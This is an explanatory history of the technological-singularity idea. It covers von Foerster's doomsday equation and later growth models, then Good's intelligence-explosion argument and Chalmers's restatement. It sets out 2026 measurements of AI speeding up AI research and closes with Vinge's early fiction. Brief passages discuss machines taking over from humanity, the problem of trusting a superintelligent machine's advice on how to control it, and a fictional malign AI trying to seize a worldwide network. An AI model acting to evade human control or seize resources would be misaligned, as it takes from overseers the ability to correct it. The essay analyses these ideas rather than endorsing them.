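One day before the population becomes infinite, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death."

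Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot also ran the formula backward "for fun", which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They explained that the assumption that people communicate with each other stops making sense that far back.

### Whether von Foerster meant it

The date was partly a joke. The physicist Victor Yakovenko says in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that von Foerster picked the day because he was born on 13 November 1911. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, as IBTimes UK points out in *End of the World Prediction*, but von Foerster's paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

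Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity. He used the equation to show that a population growing at an ever faster rate was heading for trouble. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) looked through von Foerster's papers and found that in an earlier version people were going to "choke" to death. MacEachern thinks von Foerster never revealed the trick because he had trained as a magician.

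*Science* sent him a letter it planned to print about the article, and he wrote a withering reply, then learned at the last minute that the letter was also a joke. Other critics were serious. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), adapted from another article by MacEachern, reports that mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

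Demographers also objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That is true, but the formula doesn't break this limit until about May 2025. It breaks a more realistic limit in 2002, when it requires the whole world to start growing by more than 4% a year, a rate that hardly any country has ever exceeded through births alone.

The prediction of an infinite population was a way of arguing that population growth had to stop. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) recalls von Foerster telling him that he had wanted to show that people should do something about growth before the planet's limits stopped it. The last page of the 1960 paper supports this. It proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, as a thermostat holds a temperature, by halving the birth rate to just over two children per family.

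Many people took the equation at face value anyway. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited it for decades. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee, arguing that the billions of people to come made pesticides necessary. It was also cited in a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, to argue that the government had no interest in more births.

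### Why the population left the curve

MacEachern overstates the formula's success by saying that it did better than most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s and went wrong only around 1993. The real growth rate peaked in 1963 at about 2.3% a year, when the formula gave only 1.6%. The real rate then fell while the formula's rate kept rising, and by 1990 the real rate was under 2% while the formula's was 2.7%. The totals still agreed fairly well because the real population had started above the formula's figure, which took thirty years to catch up.

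The equation assumes that whatever helps people survive also produces more of them. This was roughly true for most of history, since a better harvest meant more children lived. In the twentieth century, people began to have fewer children as they became richer. IBTimes UK lists the usual reasons, including contraception, education and jobs for women, and the move to cities. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

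Von Foerster's files contain an early version of this explanation. In November 1960 a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, wrote to him that overpopulation would soon resolve itself if women could have only the children they wanted. She was largely right, and von Foerster told her he agreed, though his equation did not account for how many children people wanted.

In October 2026, DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the world population at around 8.3 billion and noted that many demographers now worry about too few births. The predicted doomsday did not happen. PJ Media's *Dang It, We Missed 'Doomsday' Again* (2026) appeared the Monday after the predicted date. Its writer had thought a joke about doomsday would be badly timed on that Friday, when all American airliners were ordered to land.

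### Yakovenko's new fit

Yakovenko revisited the question with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of N because hyperbolic growth with k = 1 then appears as a straight line sloping down to zero, which makes any departure from it easy to see.

Yakovenko found a good straight line only from about 1700 to 2000, and it pointed to 2030. Before 3000 BCE, growth was close to exponential and so slow that the population took about 2,800 years to grow 2.7-fold. Growth then sped up gradually until around 1700, when it became about four times as fast. Von Foerster's single curve over two thousand years therefore combines at least two periods that followed different curves. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. But few people outside Britain burned much coal in 1700, and crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, may explain part of the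 change.

After 2000 the points bend away from the line and never reach zero. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

where C is a constant, t₀ is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 this behaves like the old formula, but the extra term keeps the denominator above zero, so the infinity becomes a peak of 8.23 billion people.

The formula describes the past well, but its forecast is much less convincing. Its curve is symmetrical about 2030, so it predicts that the population will fall as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062. That is an average loss of about 75 million people a year, more than the number who now die each year. There is no evidence in the data up to 2023 that the decline will mirror the rise. The UN expects growth to continue to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. DeGeurin's figure of 8.3 billion is already above Yakovenko's peak, although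 Yakovenko used World Bank numbers, which are slightly lower.

Yakovenko also shows that such data don't determine the date precisely. In the paper that Vinge put on his 2005 reading list, Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the year when the equation reaches infinity. The corresponding values of k were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and all three choices gave a decent fit to the data up to 2000.

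### People as a source of ideas

Von Foerster had said that cooperation makes populations grow, but he had not explained how. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in 1993. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast. He also assumed, following Malthus, that before modern times better technology led to larger populations rather than higher incomes. The growth rate of the population is then proportional to its size, which gives von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

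Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last Ice Age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced the furthest. By 1500 Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the inhabitants had died out. This order fits Kremer's theory, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

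His model doesn't reach infinity because it assumes that birth rates fall once incomes are high enough. After that, population no longer keeps pace with technology. World economic output also fits this account. Its doubling time shrank over thousands of years, but stopped shrinking around the time population growth began to slow.

Robin Hanson, another economist, thinks economic history is a series of separate exponential curves. In the figures Hutter quotes from him, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The first change made growth about 280 times as fast, and the second about 60 times. After another change of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson suggests machine intelligence could cause such a change.

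In Hanson's account, growth can get very fast but never becomes infinite. Yakovenko's break around 1700 fits this account better than it fits a single smooth hyperbola. But Hanson has only two earlier jumps to go on, too few to predict when a third will come or whether there will be one.

In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the hyperbolic model, so that it gives a range of futures instead of one date. He fitted it to estimates of world output over the last 12,000 years, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. Growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted. Roodman didn't think output would really become infinite, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could collapse as well as explode.

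In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, analysed two lists of major events, from the origin of life to modern computing. In both lists, the rate of events rises along a hyperbolic curve, which would become infinite in 2027 for one list and 2029 for the other. Korotayev calls this point the "21st century singularity", but he expects acceleration to end there. His view is close to the old extropian definition, which put the singularity at the bend of a logistic curve.

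The dates are very close to von Foerster's, but a list of major events is weaker evidence than a count of people. Whoever makes the list has to decide which events count as major, and people know far more about the last thousand years than about any thousand years in the Stone Age. A list made in any century would probably include more events from the recent past than from the distant past.

### Machines as a source of ideas

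Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, applied the same kind of equation to computers in 1985. Computing power per dollar normally grows exponentially because roughly the same number of people work on it. Solomonoff considered what would happen if the researchers were machines and their owners spent a fixed amount on them each year. As computers got cheaper, the same money would buy more researchers, who would make computers cheaper still. In its simplest form, with C for computing power per dollar, this gives

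dC/dt = aC²

This is von Foerster's equation with m = 1, so C becomes infinite at a finite date.

Hutter considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity and treats Yudkowsky's 1996 version as a neat summary of it, but that doesn't show that Yudkowsky had read Solomonoff. In Yudkowsky's version, the machines speed up only at the end of each doubling, and their speed becomes infinite after four years. If they speed up continuously from the same starting rate, this takes 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9.

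Under Solomonoff's model, the feedback loop that broke in the 1960s could restart. In Kremer's account, more food led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. In rich societies, extra wealth no longer leads to extra people, and raising and training a researcher takes twenty years or more. But if AI can do research, a company can add researchers by buying computers. Faster growth would then lead to more research, as it did when people were poor, but without the delay of a generation.

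For this to produce an explosion, the machines' speed has to grow faster than the difficulty of the work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Spread over about 21 doublings, that increase means each doubling took roughly 15% more work than the one before. If Solomonoff's machines faced the same increase and were twice as fast after each doubling, each doubling would take 1.15/2, or about 57%, as long as the one before. The total time would still be finite, at a little under five years instead of four.

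Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve, however good everything else becomes. Suppose computing power takes two years to double, and 10% of that time goes to things AI can't speed up, such as building factories or waiting for experiments. Even if the rest took no time, each doubling would still take 0.2 years. Growth would be exponential again, so it would never reach infinity.

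Growth would still be extremely fast, since five doublings a year make a 32-fold increase. If the slow part were 80% of the work, the doubling time would fall only from two years to about 19 months, and few people would call that a singularity. The bottleneck objection is therefore a good argument against truly infinite growth, but it is little help in estimating how fast growth could get until we know how much of the work AI can't speed up. That share could also shrink, since robots might build the factories and better simulations might replace some experiments.

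Several apparent bottlenecks could also matter more as AI improves. When machines make a product very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as they did with food after farming became more productive. An economy could have almost unlimited computation and still grow slowly because most spending goes to things that computers don't make any faster. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs that computers were escaping this limit, such as a rapidly rising share of investment, and reported that most were missing. His data predate AI systems that could do much research, so they are better evidence about ordinary computers than about Solomonoff's machines.

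Newer models are meant to cover the whole loop. In GATE, which the research group Epoch AI published in March 2025, investment in computing increases the share of tasks that AI can do, which increases output and, in turn, investment. The model also accounts for the cost of expanding production quickly. Its results depend heavily on how much computation it would take to automate everything people do, which nobody has measured.

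In November 2026, the month of the supposed doomsday, *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derived von Foerster's curve as a special case of a more general growth equation. With positive feedback, the growth rate per head is proportional to exp(Ky), where y is the population and K is positive. When Ky is small, exp(Ky) is close to 1 + Ky, and the equation becomes

dy/dt = (y + Ky²)/τ

where τ sets the pace of growth. This reaches infinity after a time of τ ln(1 + 1/(Ky₀)), where y₀ is the starting population. If Ky₀ is 0.1, for example, that time is about 2.4τ.

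The paper points out that the approximation fails near the singularity, because y is no longer small. Without the approximation, the growth equation would still reach infinity, and even sooner, because exp(Ky) is larger than 1 + Ky. To avoid this, a model has to include something that weakens the feedback, as falling birth rates did for people and bottlenecks might for machines.

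## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the tests of his argument, since 1959

I. J. Good's argument is about machines that become cleverer, whereas Solomonoff's machine researchers only become faster and more numerous. Good was British and served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team at Bletchley Park during the Second World War.

Good predicted an "explosion" in a 1959 lecture on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. He thought the explosion might lead to utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that people should give them the aim of serving human beings. He returned to the subject in talks at Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he dates his first full draft to April 1963 and the slightly amended final version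 to May 1964. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

### The steps of the argument

The famous passage is only a few sentences long:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses anybody, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
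3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The third step may not follow from the definition, because it compares the machine with one person at a time. Thousands of engineers contribute to a modern computer chip, and none of them could design it alone. A machine could surpass each of them and still fall short of all of them together. Good could reply that people would run many copies of the machine, which seems right if the copies are cheap enough.

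The fourth step is much weaker, because a machine that can design one better machine doesn't necessarily start a long chain of them. Good doesn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and later critics mostly attack this step.

The proviso in the fifth step is also odd, because people are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, but they can safely rely on its advice only if it is already on their side. James Barrat, who wrote a 2013 book on the dangers of AI, noticed this too. He says control "isn't a given", in a line quoted on a Roanoke College course page.

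### What the machine would be worth and how to build it

Good also had to explain why anyone would pay for such a machine. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for twice the price. He gave no evidence for this important assumption about returns.

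An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". That is well over 100,000 times the world's annual output at the time. He admitted that the value might be negative, since the machine might make the human race redundant. He doubted that anyone would raise more than a thousandth of a keynes, about £100 million, before seeing the machine work.

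Most of the paper is about brains, with four pages on the value of ultraintelligent machines and nearly forty on meaning, memory and groups of nerve cells, according to the contents list. Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that cells which are often active together strengthen their connections, until they form an "assembly" that can keep itself active for a short time. He proposed that each assembly contains many smaller subassemblies, which it shares with other assemblies. In his account, a few active subassemblies can reactivate the rest, so a person can recall a whole memory from a fragment. He also proposed that when an assembly dies down, some of its subassemblies stay active and influence which thought comes next.

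Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, with tiny radio transmitters and receivers connecting its parts. He was right about neural networks, which today's leading AI systems use, but these systems don't need radio to connect their parts.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The website Boys Who Cried AI includes this in its collection of failed predictions. The date was wrong, but that doesn't refute his argument, which concerns what would happen once such a machine existed.

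Good later became much more pessimistic. In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat quotes autobiographical notes from 1998 in which Good, writing in the third person, says he now suspects that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He had mentioned extermination as early as 1959, but he now thought it more likely because he expected international competition to stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines. He compared humanity to lemmings. He seems to have kept his belief in the explosion itself.

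An extract from Barrat's book, published on Gizmodo, describes how seriously Good took the duty to change his mind. As a Bayesian, he started with a personal degree of belief and updated it as evidence came in. He gave the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence can change a probability of zero.

### Chalmers's version

In 2010 David Chalmers restated the argument so that each premise could be examined separately. In his terms, AI is machine intelligence of at least human level, AI+ is more intelligent than the cleverest person, and AI++ is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that four things will happen unless what he calls a defeater gets in the way:

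1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that.
4. The world will therefore have AI++ before too long.

He sets loose time limits, so "before long" can mean centuries and "soon after" can mean decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make others, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) thought this exception might be decisive, writing that the most serious problem was that human life might end long before anyone created the singularity.

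Chalmers supports the first premise by saying the brain is a machine, so it should be possible to build something that does what it does. The second, which he calls the extension premise, depends on the method people use to reach human-level intelligence. Parents produce human-level intelligence without knowing how to produce more. If engineers copied a brain cell by cell, they might be in the same position. But if they used a method they could keep improving, such as better learning algorithms on larger computers, they could probably go further.

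The third is the amplification premise. Suppose people build a machine slightly better than themselves at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than any that people could design, and therefore better than itself, since people designed it. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

This gives a sequence of improvements, but they could become too small to matter. Chalmers therefore needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it must be able to make a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The table shows what happens when the thesis holds and when it fails, with a starting level of 1 and a first gain of 10% in every column.

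| Generation | Each gain is 1.2 times the last | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 9.53 | 2.59 | 1.21 |

If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the machines are more than 1,000 times as intelligent as the first designer after 73 generations. In the last column, they keep improving forever but never reach 1.22 times the first designer's intelligence. The three columns are still close after two generations, so a few early successes wouldn't show which one applied.

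Gains can also shrink without intelligence reaching a ceiling. If the first gain is 10% and later ones are a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, intelligence eventually passes any level, but it takes over 600 generations to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. The table also leaves out time. Steady gains of 10% produce exponential growth if every generation takes a year, and hyperbolic growth if each takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before.

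Chalmers said that denying proportionality was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. The paper received 26 commentaries, and in his reply he said he was mildly disappointed that the commentators had given this point so little attention.

### Whether the gains would shrink

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, addressed the argument in "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2016). He wrote that improvements in AI projects typically come easily at first and then get harder, so there is little reason to expect each generation to improve on the last by a constant percentage. He also distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving one's own ability to do it, since a brilliant chess player may not know how to make a better one.

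Chalmers had already suggested that the gains might grow instead. He wrote that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The comparison isn't very convincing, because Turing relied on other people's mathematics and engineering, and several other groups were designing computers at about the same time. His greater ability therefore explains only part of the result.

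The philosopher David Thorstad made the most detailed case for diminishing returns, in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). An intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he thinks most of the evidence is against it. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, as the growing number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law suggests, and that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only roughly linear gains in chess and several other fields.

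The conclusion from the chess example depends heavily on the unit used to measure skill. In the chess rating system, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, it multiplies the odds by about 1.4. Over repeated doublings, the rating therefore grows linearly while the odds grow exponentially. General intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether its growth is "proportionate" may have no definite answer.

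A better question is how much faster a smarter machine would produce the next improvement. The growing difficulty of research is a weaker objection than it looks, because a machine that doubled its research speed with each improvement would easily keep up with the 15% rise in difficulty per doubling under Moore's law. Thorstad's evidence would be decisive only if difficulty grew faster than machines' ability to handle it. The figures for chips don't show that, and nobody has comparable figures for general intelligence.

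However, a mind can get faster without getting more intelligent. Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight, and Walsh used the same example. Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a society living inside computers that keep getting faster. If its members and their surroundings speed up equally, they notice nothing, and each solves exactly the same problems as before, while people outside see only a blur. The members become more capable only if they speed up relative to their surroundings, or if each mind gets more computing power to think with. Hutter also pointed out that some tasks have a ceiling, since a program that already plays a game perfectly can't play it better by becoming more intelligent.

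Yudkowsky replied to the sceptics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked how much more intelligent a mind can become by using its intelligence to improve itself. He thought the history of human technology couldn't settle this, since the engineers' brains stayed the same while their computers improved. He considered human evolution better evidence. Our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and our ancestors acquired them within a few million years. He argued that if each step had been much harder than the one before, evolution should have slowed drastically long before it produced us.

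This is a fairly good argument against a sharp rise in difficulty just above the chimpanzee's level, but it isn't evidence about self-improvement, because our ancestors didn't design their children's brains. It also doesn't show that brain size explains human success. In a debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, Robin Hanson argued that humans succeeded largely by sharing discoveries, which accumulated across societies. In his view, a single machine in a laboratory would have trouble outpacing everyone else.

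### What AI is doing to AI research

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research on AI for people to start measuring the effect. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes some observers who saw this as leading to full automation and others who saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Measurements since then have covered single tasks, research judgment or the overall pace of progress, and only those of overall pace come close to testing Good's fourth step.

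Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

A large increase in code can speed up research only slightly, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. Economists expect this kind of bottleneck to limit growth, and computer scientists describe it with Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The work then takes 0.7 + 0.3/8, or about 74%, of the original time, so research goes only 36% faster. Anthropic noticed such a bottleneck when its staff could no longer review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

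Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one piece of code for multiplying matrices by 23%. Google uses that code to train its Gemini models, and the speedup cut their training time by about 1%. The code must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

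OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on whole research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves finished models. OpenAI concludes that humans are still central to the work.

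### Whether AI can choose the experiments

If machines can complete the tasks people set but can't decide what to try next, people will still have to make those decisions, and the pace of improvement will depend on them.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of this ability, which they call experimental research taste. They wrote eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. For each problem, a model designs an experiment, receives the result, and designs the next. They measure taste by how much computing power the model's experiments need to match the best expert's score, so a model that needs half as much has twice the taste. Taste in this sense multiplies the value of a laboratory's computing power for experiments.

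This bears directly on the bottleneck argument, because a researcher who needs fewer experiments spends less time waiting for them. Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months, and since then it has doubled about every three months. But Jaffe and Sherburn give a range of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the recent figure, which implies anything from a fivefold to a 130-fold increase per year. They also set the problems themselves, so the test doesn't measure the ability to choose what is worth studying. And it shows that design ability rose but not why, so human researchers and larger computers could have produced the whole trend without any feedback from AI.

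Anthropic ran a looser test of judgment on its own staff's work. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

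Claude did much better on a complete project. Its agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and they designed all the experiments themselves. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The project still shows that a machine can do many rounds of research without help when it has a clear score to aim for.

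### Whether progress itself has sped up

Good's argument depends on better AI speeding up AI progress overall, and AI companies give different accounts of whether this is happening. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved.

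At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the *Financial Times*. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports him as saying that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models. Google had released a new model, Neon, since the October report, which may explain some of the difference. But Argon, the model the report covers, was one of the four recent releases Mathur lists, so timing probably doesn't explain all of it. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) points out that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect. The interview is also weaker evidence than the October finding, which comes from a formal risk assessment, because Kavukcuoglu was explaining how his company caught up with its rivals.

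The most dramatic numbers at Anthropic come from staff estimates. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold gain very unlikely, if that means AI helps as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

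There is good reason to doubt programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial in 2025, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and banned on others. Afterward they believed that the tools had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with them. The tools are now badly out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of what AI does for programmers today, but it still shows how wrong people can be about their own productivity.

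The trial came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR published the strongest evidence so far of an overall speed-up. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In October, employees estimated their own gains at up to 12 times, but METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence.

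Taken at face value, these figures imply that AI contributed less than the headline figure suggests. The company's benchmark index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That roughly agrees with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). But METR thought the public version of that report understated the acceleration, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

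METR's estimate has other weaknesses. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones where AI improves fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Human inventions can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

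Good's argument requires each improvement in the models to speed up research again, so even a real doubling of speed is not enough for an explosion. If AI makes research twice as fast and the speed then stays constant, Anthropic will get two years of progress every year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the repeated speedup is already under way, and that a naive extrapolation puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One doubling can't show whether the speed will keep rising, for the same reason that the first two rows of the table above can't show which column we are in.

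METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Anthropic removed the analysis of those bottlenecks from the public report, which thezvi complains about. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster.

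## Vernor Vinge and the novelists who answered him, 1966–2005

I. J. Good explained how machines might surpass people, but he said little about what the world would be like afterward. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, came to that question as a novelist. He wanted to set stories in the future but found that superhuman minds made it very hard to say what would happen there.

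### The story Campbell said nobody could write

In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that in 1962, during his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He described the plot to his younger sister, who said it sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee used in the early experiments. He wrote about the chimpanzee instead, and John W. Campbell bought the story for *Analog*.

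In "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a chimpanzee named Norman thinks with the help of a distant computer. A fault has left the computer connected to the US government's central files, and within six weeks Norman has absorbed everything in them. He escapes from the most secure base in America and uncovers a Soviet spy the army had missed. His mind breaks down when he strays too far from the computer.

The general in charge, Pederson, wants to make sure nobody ever tries the technique on a person. He reasons that people could beat something smarter than themselves only by luck. Then he learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders means to be next, so he decides he has to use the technique on a person before they do.

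Much of Vinge's later argument is already in this story. Pederson sees that the device differs from other inventions because it increases people's ability to invent. He believes nobody can suppress it, and he expects the world to become "unimaginably different". Vinge planned the story three years before Good's famous paper came out, so the paper can't have given him the idea. But he wrote in 2001 that his outlook in the 1960s came from ideas that Good, W. Ross Ashby and the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had "put into the air". A scientist in the story speaks of "human-computer symbiosis", and Licklider had published a paper called "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960.

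Vinge never wrote the story about the man. He tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge took this as practical advice to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them only as children or in disguise.

Campbell's rule is too strict for characters who merely think faster than humans. A novelist can spend a month on a decision that a character makes in a second, and can arrange the plot so that the decision turns out well. Neither technique helps a novelist write a mind whose thoughts no human could have in any amount of time.

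Vinge concluded that anyone who tries to foresee the future faces the same barrier. That is a big inference, because a story needs much more detail than a forecast. A forecaster may only need to know who ends up in control, while a novelist has to know what the superhuman character says in everyday conversation.

### A panel, a column and a missing human race

In *True Names* (1981), Vinge briefly broke Campbell's rule. Salon (1999) describes the story as a battle between computer experts, who go by online aliases, and a malign artificial intelligence that wants to control a worldwide network. The heroes take over so much of the network's computing power that they become superhuman for a while, and Vinge narrates this as it happens from one hero's point of view. Their enemy avoids live conversation because it thinks too slowly. Vinge later cited the story as depicting a human-level mind on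 inadequate hardware.

In *Lightspeed*'s interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge says he first used the word "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. He told the audience that the effects of past inventions had been surprising but understandable. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, he would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could ever explain our world to a goldfish. As Vinge spoke, it occurred to him that this was like a black hole, which lets out only a few kinds of information.

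In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that this transition would be as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. But the event horizon is what hides the centre, so Vinge named his idea after the singularity and gave it the properties of the horizon. This may be one reason people still disagree about what the word means.

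He also complained in the column that science-fiction writers setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge probably found the word "singularity" in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of von Neumann only after he had chosen it himself. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, he again said that the term had occurred to him on the 1982 panel. He mentioned Ulam only when describing his search for precursors for a talk NASA had asked him to give in the early 1990s. But he was remembering events from nineteen years earlier, and he could have read the obituary long before the panel and forgotten it.

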